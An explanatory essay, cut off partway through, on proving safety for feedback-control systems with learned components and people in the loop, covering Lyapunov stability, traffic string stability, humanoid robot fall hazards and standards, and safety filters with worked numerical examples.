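# Safe control of learning-enabled systems that interact with humans

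## Feedback loops with a learned component and a person in them

Control engineering is the study of machines that act, measure the result and act again. Examples include a car that keeps its distance from the traffic ahead and an insulin pump that doses according to its wearer's blood sugar. More and more of these machines choose their actions with the help of a learned component, which is a model, predictor or controller that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Often a person is also in the loop, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car or the wearer of the pump. Engineers can use control theory, the mathematics behind the field, to prove that some of these systems settle down after a disturbance and never leave a region that the designer permits. Such a proof makes the people around the system safe only if a handful of assumptions outside the proof also hold.

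The usual first example of a feedback loop is a household furnace, and Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* begins with it. A sensor on the wall measures the room temperature, and a controller compares it with the setting. If the room is too cold, the controller opens a gas valve, and the furnace burns until the room is slightly warmer than the setting. Meanwhile, the house loses heat through its walls at a rate that depends on the weather. Engineers call this heat loss the disturbance, because it changes the temperature and the controller cannot set it. The furnace and the temperature affect each other, which makes this a closed loop, a system that measures its outputs and uses them to choose its next inputs. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) points out that such circular influence makes simple reasoning from cause to effect unreliable.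 Engineers therefore analyse the loop as a whole.

A calculation in the Pearson chapter shows the benefit of feedback for a car cruising at 65 mph. With the throttle fixed in advance and no measurement of speed (an open loop), a 1% uphill grade slows the car to 60 mph. If the controller instead corrects the throttle in proportion to the speedometer error, using the textbook's choice of gain, the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 mph, which is 101 times less, even though the controller has no information about the hill. But there is a limit to how strongly a feedback loop can correct. In a public-address system with too much gain, the feedback itself causes a squeal.

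Most of the theory uses one general form for all of this, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

The index $k$ counts time steps and $f$ describes the dynamics. The input $u_k$ is what the controller sets (the gas valve), and $w_k$ is the disturbance. The state $x_k$ is the set of quantities that, with future inputs and disturbances, determine how the system evolves. In Åström and Murray's example of the planets, the state consists of the current positions and velocities, which are enough to predict the orbits without the earlier history. The policy, also called the controller, is the rule $u_k = \pi(x_k)$ that turns the state into the next input. In practice, the policy usually has to work from a sensor measurement $y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$ with noise $v_k$, because sensors seldom measure the state itself.

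### Where learning enters

Engineers can learn the model $f$, typically by keeping the physics they trust and adding a fitted term for the rest, such as the effect of different terrain on an off-road vehicle. Some model error, the difference between the model's predictions and the real system's behavior, always remains. Schoellig and colleagues include that error in the disturbance $w_k$, along with the wind and the weather. The robust theorems they review hold for every disturbance inside a bounded set, so the guarantees depend on someone supplying a bound that covers the model error.

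Perception and prediction can also be learned. For example, one neural network estimates a pedestrian's position from camera images, and another may predict where she will walk next. A perception network's error depends on the environment in complicated ways, so a fixed bound on that error is hard to justify. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) therefore starts with a perfect observer and a controller that together would keep the system inside a safe set, and bases its safety condition for the real system on this idealised pair.

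Finally, the policy can be learned, either by imitating an expert or by reinforcement learning, which improves the policy through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. This approach needs the least prior knowledge but gives the least assurance. According to Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods, reinforcement learning without a model provides no closed-loop guarantee on its own. Engineers who want one have to add it, for instance with a safety filter that checks each proposed action at runtime and changes any that would leave no safe way to continue.

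*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) also allows for learning the constraints, the conditions that define safe operation. The designer may start with incomplete knowledge of them and estimate the missing part from data. The boundary between safe and unsafe operation is then subject to estimation error.

### Where the person stands

Thermostats with motion detectors now learn when people are usually at home and set the temperature accordingly. This is a harmless example of a feedback loop with a learned component and people in it. In systems that can hurt someone, the person's role in the loop matters a good deal.

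The person in the loop may simply share the system's surroundings. An autonomous car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who don't take instructions from it. The person may also operate or supervise the system, as an airline pilot does with automated flight control. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes such systems as negotiating for control with the pilot. In other systems, the machine controls the person's own condition. A healthy pancreas holds blood glucose near 90 mg per 100 mL by releasing insulin when the level is high and glucagon when it is low. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor takes over the insulin half of that loop, so the process it controls is in the wearer's body. Recommender systems and chatbots also belong in this group to the extent that they change what people believe or how they feel. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural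 Resource Governance* (2018) lists social media and networks of opinion formation, alongside home heating, among systems that have humans as "the objects of control".

Other authors use different categories. Samad (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, describes four templates: the human in the plant (the process under control), the human in the controller, a symbiosis of human and machine control, and humans in loops with many agents. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* has a separate level for prosthetics, exoskeletons and neurostimulators, where it is hard to tell whether the person or the device is in control. Categories overlap in any scheme. For example, a pump wearer who tells the device about a coming meal is both patient and operator. The coarser division into road user, operator and patient is still useful because the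 argument below relies on a different assumption for people in each position.

A person in any of these positions, unlike the weather, can respond to what the machine does. The cold outside does not respond to a thermostat, but the people inside may open a window. Bajcsy and Fisac model this by giving the human an action, which changes the world alongside the machine's action, and an internal state of beliefs and intentions, which changes with what the machine does. The machine cannot observe that internal state directly and has to estimate it. A designer can fix a behaviour bound, the set of human actions against which the design guarantees safety, and then treat the person as a worst-case opponent who may choose any action in that set.

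### From a theorem to safety

The word "safety" has two meanings in this literature. For Schoellig and colleagues it means that the system satisfies its state and input constraints over time. Bajcsy and Fisac define it as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, where failures include physical injury, financial ruin and psychological harm. A theorem delivers safety in the constraint sense. The people in the loop care about the other one. The case that control theory suffices is a claim that the gap between the two can be closed, and it takes five assumptions to close it:

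1. Theorem: under the policy, the modelled state stays inside the constraint set (the states that the designer permits) at every step, from every permitted starting state, for every disturbance inside the stated bound and every human action inside the behaviour bound.
2. State assumption: the model's state contains everything that harm depends on.
3. Model assumption: the model error stays within a known bound.
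4. Constraint assumption: the constraint set excludes everything that counts as harm.
5. Behaviour assumption: people stay within the behaviour bound, and the bound does not shift in response to the design.
6. Supervision assumption: the people on whom the design relies, such as a safety driver or a nurse, act as the designer assumed.
7. Therefore, within the operating conditions (the circumstances for which the designer claims the guarantee), the system does no harm.

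The conclusion follows. Suppose that harm did occur at some step. By the state assumption, the harm would show up in the modelled state, and by the constraint assumption that state would lie outside the constraint set. But the model, behaviour and supervision assumptions together place the real system among the cases that the theorem covers, and in all of those the state is inside. That is a contradiction, so the harm did not occur. (Perception errors count as model error here, since $h$ is part of the model. If the theorem only bounds the probability of leaving the constraint set, the conclusion weakens to a probability as well.)

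Because the argument is valid, a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the complaint that mathematics cannot capture human beings is too general to identify one. Defending the argument is harder, because all of the premises must hold at once, in the same operating conditions. Refuting one premise removes the proof of safety, but the system may still be safe for some other reason.

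Each of the five assumptions can fail while the theorem remains true. The thermostat shows how the state assumption can fail. If it is set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, someone in the study can be shivering even though the controller does exactly what its designer proved it would, because the state doesn't include the study's temperature. This happened at home to one of the textbook's authors after new ovens were installed on the other side of the thermostat's wall.

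The bound on a learned model's error often comes from the same statistics that produced the model. Bayesian linear regression, one method in Schoellig and colleagues' overview, fits the dynamics as a weighted sum of functions that the engineer picks beforehand. It also computes an error bar from the data. If the real dynamics are not a weighted sum of those functions, the error bar is too narrow, and the calculation gives no sign of the problem.

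For the constraint assumption, Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set, in which some critical need goes unmet, from the inferred one, which contains the situations that the AI system's internal representation marks as possible failures. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, so the two sets nearly coincide for crashes. A chatbot that produces a racist remark may receive no signal of how it affected the reader. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that their central theorem, on safety filters for interaction between people and AI, guarantees only that the system stays out of the inferred set, and only as long as the person stays inside the behaviour bound.

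How believable a behaviour bound is varies greatly between applications. In aircraft collision avoidance, the bound consists of physical limits on thrust and angle of attack. On a road or in a conversation, the designer has to choose whether to allow every action a person could possibly take or exclude some, such as knowingly doing the harmful thing. It is easier to overlook the assumption that the bound will still hold once people adapt to the system. If drivers came to trust an automatic brake and followed more closely because of it, their behaviour would no longer fit the original bound, and the proof would not cover them.

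The Pearson chapter retells a piece of engineering folklore, without date or place, that bears on the supervision assumption. A new employee at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a temperature reading below 300°. His supervisor came by, noticed that the batch was dangerously hot, and found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The textbook uses the story to show that automatic control is sometimes better than manual. It equally shows the danger of a badly chosen constraint, because the instruction limited the reading rather than the temperature of the batch. An automatic controller with a faulty sensor could have made the same mistake.

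The premises also trade off against one another, so the defender must do more than check each one separately. A designer can make the behaviour assumption almost trivially true by widening the bound to cover anything a person might do. The theorem is then harder to prove, and even with a proof, the machine may be too cautious to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac report that rigidly pessimistic bounds have often led to overcautious automation even in ordinary encounters. Adding variables to the state likewise makes the state assumption easier to satisfy, but it leaves more dynamics to model and more error to bound. The most thorough method of computing safe sets, which works through a grid of all possible states, also requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

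Researchers in learning-based control supply the theorems and are, on the whole, the optimists. Schoellig and colleagues review ten years of sessions at their field's main conference, covering 182 papers with applications from racing cars to the tapering of medication. They see the remaining work largely as a matter of scale: richer policies, larger systems, and constraints that extend beyond collision avoidance to everyday common sense. Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee can rest only on what the engineer assumed in setting up the problem, and their review leaves out perception and multi-agent systems. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, want to extend control theory to AI systems in general, but concede that its methods rest on explicit equations and do not carry over directly to systems that consist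 of fitted data. Bajcsy and Fisac take a middle position. They want control theory's guarantees, but think its models of people have so far been too rigid, and have taken too little account of context, to support them.

The doubters think that safety also depends on incentives, operators and organisations, which the equations usually leave out. *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, by Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, named incorporating models of human behaviour into formal feedback control as the most important open challenge for systems with people in the loop. *Weak Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems* (2018) notes that people's priorities may be private, or may conflict with those of whoever runs the system. It proposes a control-theoretic remedy in which the controller offers a set of acceptable actions and the person picks one. *Human-Centricity in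 Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of industrial systems, draws on a review by Clemmensen and colleagues that combined 60 papers with interviews of practitioners. That review found systematic discrepancies between how academic papers conceive of trust, oversight and control and how industrial experts experience them. If that is right, the supervision assumption is more doubtful than the others, because designers who rely on the research literature would be basing their proofs on an inaccurate model of the operator.

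## What a stability guarantee says and leaves out

The theorem at the head of that argument guarantees that a system stays inside its constraint set. Control engineers often prove a different property, that the closed loop is stable. A stability proof describes where a system ends up after a disturbance, and it can hold for a system that hurts someone on the way there. The two properties are easy to confuse because in ordinary speech "unstable" means roughly the same as "dangerous".

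### Lyapunov's method

An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves if nothing disturbs it, such as a pendulum hanging straight down. Engineers usually choose coordinates that put it at $x = 0$. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that any run starting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, runs that start close enough converge to it. A frictionless pendulum given a small push keeps up the same small swing forever, so its equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable. Friction makes the swing die out, so the equilibrium of a pendulum with friction is asymptotically stable.

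A stronger property, exponential stability, also sets a rate of return. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, defines it in continuous time. The version for discrete steps is

$$\|x_k\| \le m\,\rho^k\,\|x_0\|,$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $m$ is a constant. The constant looks harmless, but a good deal of danger can hide in it.

To check any of these properties directly, an engineer would have to solve the equations for every starting state, which is rarely possible when they are nonlinear. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this, now known as his direct method. The engineer looks for a function $V$ that assigns one number to each state, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl, and checks three conditions:

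- $V(0) = 0$;
- $V(x) > 0$ at every other state;
- $V(x_{k+1}) < V(x_k)$ whenever $x_k \neq 0$.

If $V$ and the dynamics are continuous, these conditions imply asymptotic stability. $V$ keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. That limit is zero, because at any higher level the third condition would force $V$ to keep falling. If $V$ also grows without bound far from the equilibrium, the system converges from every starting state.

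$V$ must strictly decrease. El Mabsout's survey requires only that $V$ never increase, which is not enough to support its conclusion that the system will eventually reach its target. For example, starting from 1, the system $x_{k+1} = -x_k$ keeps $V = x^2$ constant and alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

A system with a single state shows the method at work. Suppose that

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k.$$

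Without control, any error grows by 20% at each step. The policy $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$ changes this to $x_{k+1} = 0.7\,x_k$, so an error of 10 shrinks to 7, then 4.9, then 3.43. With $V = x^2$, the new value is $0.49\,x_k^2$, so $V$ falls by 51% at every step, from every state. The method is useful mainly for systems whose equations, unlike this one, can't be solved directly.

The three conditions are the same however the engineer obtained the policy. A neural network could replace the rule $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$, but someone would then have to verify that $V$ falls at every state in the region, including those where the training data are sparse. The state also doesn't have to be physical. When a company keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced, whether the successive models converge is also a question of stability.

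### Disturbances that never stop

So far the disturbance has struck once and gone away. On a real road the wind keeps blowing, and the state never quite reaches the equilibrium. Input-to-state stability is the property that covers this case. It requires a bound of the form

$$\|x_k\| \le \beta(\|x_0\|, k) + \gamma\Big(\max_{j<k} \|w_j\|\Big).$$

The first term depends on the starting error and decays to zero as the number of steps grows. The second depends only on the largest disturbance so far, and $\gamma$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. A bounded disturbance therefore leaves a bounded residual error, and a smaller disturbance gives a smaller bound.

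Adding a disturbance to the scalar example gives $x_{k+1} = 0.7\,x_k + w_k$. If $|w_k|$ never exceeds $W$, then

$$|x_k| \le 0.7^k\,|x_0| + \frac{W}{1 - 0.7}.$$

The effect of each gust shrinks by 30% per step, but new gusts arrive before the earlier effects have died out. In the worst case, the effects add up to $W(1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + \dots)$, or about $3.3W$. If $x$ is a car's speed error and each gust can change it by at most 0.3 mph, the error ends up within about 1 mph of zero.

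Because Schoellig and colleagues count model error as part of the disturbance, input-to-state stability also converts a bound on that error into a bound on the state. But the error may have no bound. Suppose the learned coefficient is 1.2 and the true one is 1.6. The model error is then $0.4\,x_k$, which has no fixed limit because it grows with the state. The real loop follows $x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k$ and diverges, even though the proof is correct for the learned model. With this policy, the real loop is input-to-state stable only if the true coefficient is below 1.5.

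### Stable systems that break their limits

El Mabsout's survey uses an oven to distinguish stability from safety. The safety requirement is that the temperature never reach 400°F, which would damage the components. The stability requirement is that the temperature converge to the desired 200°F. In this example, the heater setting steadily shrinks the gap between the actual and desired temperatures, so an oven that starts below 400°F meets both requirements.

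With a second state variable the two can come apart. Take

$$x_{1,k+1} = 0.9\,x_{1,k} + x_{2,k}, \qquad x_{2,k+1} = 0.9\,x_{2,k}.$$

We can think of $x_1$ as a car's distance from the centre of its lane and $x_2$ as its sideways drift. On its own, each shrinks by 10% per step, but the drift also adds to the distance. The car starts in the centre of the lane with a drift of 1, and a cyclist is 2 units away. The function $V = x_1^2 + 30\,x_2^2$ satisfies all three of Lyapunov's conditions, so the system is asymptotically stable.

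| Step | Distance $x_1$ | Drift $x_2$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 0.73 | 21.8 |
| 9 | 3.87 | 0.39 | 19.5 |
| 25 | 1.99 | 0.07 | 4.1 |

The car passes the cyclist's position at step 3, reaches its farthest point, 3.87, at steps 9 and 10, and returns within the limit only at step 25. $V$ falls throughout because the shrinking drift outweighs the growing distance. The exponential bound also holds, but only with a constant $m$ above 3.8, and a reader who looks only at the decay rate would miss the excursion.

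The same function $V$ can still guarantee that the constraint holds if the engineer restricts where the system may start. From any state with $V \le 4$, $V$ never increases, and since $x_1^2 \le V$, the distance never exceeds 2. These states form an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. The car in the table started outside this set, at $V = 30$, so the guarantee does not cover it.

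Conversely, a system can stay within its limits forever and never settle. The rule $x_{k+1} = 4x_k(1 - x_k)$ keeps any value that starts between 0 and 1 within that range. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and 0.59, and for almost every starting value the sequence never settles. An oven that kept swinging between 150°F and 350°F would be hard to bake with, but it would never exceed the 400°F limit.

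Engineers who want both properties must specify both. El Mabsout does so in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. One clause of his oven specification requires the temperature to eventually come within 10 degrees of the target and stay there. Another allows the temperature to exceed 400°F if it drops back below that limit within one second and stays there for at least ten seconds. Whether a one-second breach is tolerable depends on what is in the oven, or in the car's path, which Lyapunov's conditions don't account for.

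### Stable cars in an unstable line

A stability guarantee for each machine may also not hold for a group of them. In a line of cars, each with an automatic controller that follows the car ahead, each controller is stable if every follower settles at the right distance when the leader drives steadily. But if the leader briefly slows by 2 mph, and each follower's change of speed is 1.1 times that of the car in front, the twentieth follower slows by $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times as much as the leader, or more than 13 mph. At a factor of 0.9, it would slow by about a quarter of a mile per hour.

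A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car, however long the line is. For identical linear controllers this roughly means that a follower's speed must not swing more widely than that of the car ahead, at any frequency of oscillation. Delay makes the condition harder to meet, because a follower that reacts late has to brake harder. (A human operator's reaction delay can destabilise a single machine as well.)

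In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around, about one every 10 metres, and asked the drivers to cruise at around 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, lane changes or obstacles. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, then small variations in speed grew until several cars at a time had to stop, and the jam travelled backwards round the ring at roughly 20 km/h. The circle makes the effect worse than on an open road, because the last car's disturbance reaches the first car again. Still, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary driving can create a jam without any outside cause.

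Automation alone does not fix this. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) fitted models to data from seven production cars of the 2018 model year and found all seven string unstable. When they drove a line of identical cars with the system on, a 6 mph disturbance at the front grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's system disengaged and the driver had to take over. This kind of controller measures the gap to the car ahead, but its state includes nothing about the cars behind. The state assumption therefore fails, because the model omits the people most exposed to the amplified braking.

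One well-chosen controller can nevertheless smooth traffic around a whole ring. *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments on a 260-metre track with just over 20 cars, one of which could drive under computer control. The researchers waited for stop-and-go waves to form, then switched the controller on. Its hand-written rule was essentially to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average and let the gap ahead absorb the stopping and starting. The waves largely disappeared, hard braking became rare, and fuel consumption fell by around 40% in the best run. In another run, a trained human driver also damped the waves by holding a speed the researchers gave him, so the benefit came from the driving rule and did not depend on a machine carrying it out.

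A ring has one lane, so nobody can cut in. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and the Tennessee transport department, tested the idea in ordinary morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It ran 100 cars with modified cruise control over several days, while roadside cameras recorded the vehicles along about four miles of the highway. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with two layers. A central planner used live traffic data to send target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car determined how the car followed them.

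The team trained some of the in-car controllers by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed speeds recorded on the same highway. The reward favoured low fuel use, including that of the human drivers behind. It penalised gaps that were too short, and also gaps that were too long, because other drivers move into them. On some of the cars, the learned policy set only the desired speed and following distance, and the manufacturer's cruise control handled acceleration and braking.

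Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, later reported a trend of 15 to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars, along with smaller variations in speed. They acknowledge that precise measurement from that much video is difficult. The estimate also compares drivers nearer to a controlled car with drivers further away, who were not randomly assigned to those positions, and it relies on an energy model applied to the recorded movements. The results are encouraging for fuel use and smoothness, but a few mornings with 100 cars cannot show an effect on crashes, and a measured average does not prove that disturbances will shrink whenever such cars join the traffic.

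### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When something unexpected happens with most industrial machines, engineers can simply cut the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor then stops moving, or its brakes hold it. A two-legged robot balances by constantly correcting its posture, so cutting the power makes it fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes walking robots as operating in "managed instability". The study, by a group at the engineering association IEEE, draws on a database of more than 160 humanoid models and gives an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Nearly all have hard shells. A robot that collapses could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

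Some humanoid robots weigh even more, nearly 200 pounds, according to *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Makers told the Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety because so few humanoids work next to people yet.

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, recounts in *Built for the Real World* that it once added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard, because Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. The company then moved a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, in which the machine comes to a controlled halt before the power goes off. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until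 the robot can stop without toppling. This fallback policy is sensible, but it is itself a feedback loop that needs a charged battery, working joints and a correct estimate of the robot's posture, and one of these may be missing in an emergency. Agility judged that even this was not enough and kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

Other makers try to prevent falls or limit the harm they cause. Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, its 176-pound robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the hazard by giving up legs and mounting the arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom.

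In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it wants to operate without barriers. According to the company's announcement, the robot monitors its surroundings for people and moves away, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting has a sound basis in control theory, because a robot that is already low and on a broad base has a much shorter distance to fall if it loses power. But the robot relies on cameras and AI algorithms to detect people early enough to sit down in time. The stability problem is therefore partly a perception problem, and a learned detector's errors are hard to bound.

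Keeping away from people also limits what the robot can do. Wise, a robotics specialist, told Tech Briefs that a humanoid is valuable because it can touch things, which is hard to combine with a rule of never touching anything. Prather and Keller expect future robots to help people out of bed, a task beyond the present standard for collaborative robots. Once a robot and a person hold each other, or carry a table together, each is part of the other's feedback loop. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, warn that a mismatch between their intentions can destabilise the coupled system. As in the line of cars, the pair can be unstable even if each partner balances well alone. A common remedy is to make the robot yield to a push like a spring with a damper, but a robot that yields too far loses its balance. Many designs therefore give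 balance strict priority over yielding, which protects the person from a fall but may make the contact less comfortable.

There is no finished safety standard for robots that balance actively. According to the British standards body BSI, existing standards leave a gap. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots "with actively controlled stability", whether on legs or balancing wheels. The project's official page, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

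ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish the standard around May 2028. By June 2026 a committee draft was out for consultation. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the committee was still reviewing the text in September 2026, with a vote among 89 member countries to follow. Agility plans to give customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so the robot may be working among people a year before the standard exists.

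Manufacturers play a large part in the drafting. Tech Briefs lists employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility among the leaders of the American delegation. They are among the people who know the most about falling robots and also have the most to lose from strict rules. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That leaves room for learned controllers, but manufacturers would have to show in some other way that their controllers achieve those outcomes.

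The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part will cover installing the robots in particular applications. For homes, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Prather and Keller find that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without help. They want an accepted safety standard in place before humanoids work around untrained people.

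## Constraint guarantees, invariant sets and safety filters

A car travelling at 10 m/s (about 22 mph) is 14 m from a crossing that a pedestrian is walking across. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The constraint is that the car must not enter the crossing while the pedestrian is on it. Suppose a learned policy accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second. The car covers 5.25 m, which leaves it 8.75 m from the crossing at 11 m/s. It still hasn't broken the constraint, but it now needs 12.1 m to stop, so even at full braking it will enter the crossing at about 5.8 m/s.

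A system can still be obeying its limits when a violation has already become unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. To deal with it, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the constraint set, which contains the states that break no limit now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can go on obeying the limits forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 mph is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. Safety guarantees therefore have to be about the safe set.

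### Forward and control invariance

The set in the lane-keeping example was forward invariant, meaning runs that start in it stay in it under one given policy. A set is control invariant if, at every state in it, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. This property does not depend on which policy is running.

For the crossing, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$. If $d$ is the distance to the crossing, then

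$$b = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The safe set consists of the states with $b \ge 0$. The car starts with $b = 14 - 10 = 4$.

This set is control invariant because full braking leaves $b$ unchanged. In a time $t$ of full braking, the car covers $vt - 2.5t^2$, and its stopping distance falls by the same amount, from $v^2/10$ to $(v - 5t)^2/10$. The set is not forward invariant under the learned policy, because half a second of acceleration took $b$ from 4 to −3.35. A car with $b < 0$ enters the crossing even under full braking, so this is the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set, which control theorists call the viability kernel.

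Engineers often settle for a smaller set, such as one derived from a Lyapunov function. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a set can leave out many safe states. A controller confined to it could brake for pedestrians who are in no danger.

### Hard, probabilistic and average constraints

Papers that describe a method as "safe" can mean guarantees of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels. They write a constraint as $c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0$, where $c$ could be $-d$ for the crossing. A hard constraint holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds at each step with at least a stated probability $p$:

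$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p.$$

Even when the probability of satisfying the constraints at each step is high, a violation can be likely over many steps. If $p = 0.99$ and violations at different steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation may be as low as $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With half-second steps, 100 steps is only 50 seconds of driving.

The weakest level only encourages the system to respect the constraint. Reinforcement learning often uses a version that limits an expected total,

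$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k, u_k)\Big] \le D,$$

where $c$ now measures the cost of violations and $D$ is a budget. Researchers call a problem with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process. If each step inside an occupied crossing costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a policy can drive into the crossing for one step on every hundredth trip and still satisfy the constraint.

Brunke and colleagues' formula sums the constraint function itself, which is negative when there is room to spare, so a long stretch of driving far from any pedestrian could offset a collision. Counting only violations avoids this, but the limit still applies to an average over trips. Such a limit seems reasonable for something like passenger discomfort, which matters mainly in total, but it is a poor fit for collisions.

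### Filtering the car's next action

A safety filter enforces the hard version by replacing the proposed input $u_{\text{des}}$ with the nearest input that keeps the car in the safe set:

$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u}\; (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(x_{k+1}) \ge 0, \quad u \ge -5.$$

After half a second with input $u$, the car at the crossing is $9 - 0.125u$ metres away and travels at $10 + 0.5u$. Its new margin is therefore

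$$b = 9 - 0.125u - \frac{(10 + 0.5u)^2}{10} = -1 - 1.125u - 0.025u^2.$$

The policy's proposed input, $u = 2$, gives a margin of −3.35, and coasting, $u = 0$, gives −1, so both are unsafe. The margin reaches zero at $u \approx -0.91$ and is positive for harder braking, up to the limit of 5 m/s². The filter applies the permitted input closest to the proposal, which is braking at about 0.91 m/s².

The car is then 9.11 m from the crossing, travelling at 9.55 m/s, and needs all 9.11 m to stop. If the policy keeps proposing acceleration, the filter must brake at the full 5 m/s² from this point on, and the car stops at the edge of the crossing. A real design would add a buffer.

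### Three ways to build the filter

This safe set was easy to find by hand because the car has only two state variables and the best response is obvious. For harder systems, Schoellig and colleagues compare three approaches, which differ mainly in how much computation they require in advance.

#### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

This method finds the largest safe set by working backwards from failure. Let $g(x)$ be the margin by which a state satisfies the constraint, which for the car is the distance $d$. In discrete time, the computer looks for a function $R$ with

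$$R(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_u \min_w R\big(f(x, u, w)\big) \Big\}.$$

$R(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller always picks the best input and the disturbance is always the worst possible. The state $x$ is safe if $R(x) \ge 0$. Since $R$ appears on both sides of the equation, we compute it by starting with $R = g$ and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass extends the horizon by one step and adds to the unsafe set the states from which failure is unavoidable within that horizon. For the car without disturbances, $R$ equals $b$.

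Nearly all the computation happens before the system runs. Online, the filter only looks up $R$ and keeps it from going negative. The advance computation needs a grid over all the state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points. Hobbs and colleagues give an example of two aircraft in formation, whose positions and velocities make up eight variables, so a grid at the same resolution would have $10^{16}$ points. Using only relative positions and velocities would cut this to four variables and $10^8$ points, which is manageable, but few systems simplify so easily. Neural networks can approximate the function for larger systems, as Bajcsy and Fisac note, but the engineer then has another learned component to verify.

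#### Control barrier functions

Here the engineer supplies the function $b$ and the filter requires

$$b\big(f(x_k, u_k)\big) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big).$$

The function $\alpha$ is continuous and increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(r) \le r$. It limits how much of the margin the system may use up in one step. With $\alpha(r) = r$, the condition is $b(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$, which is the filter in the worked example.

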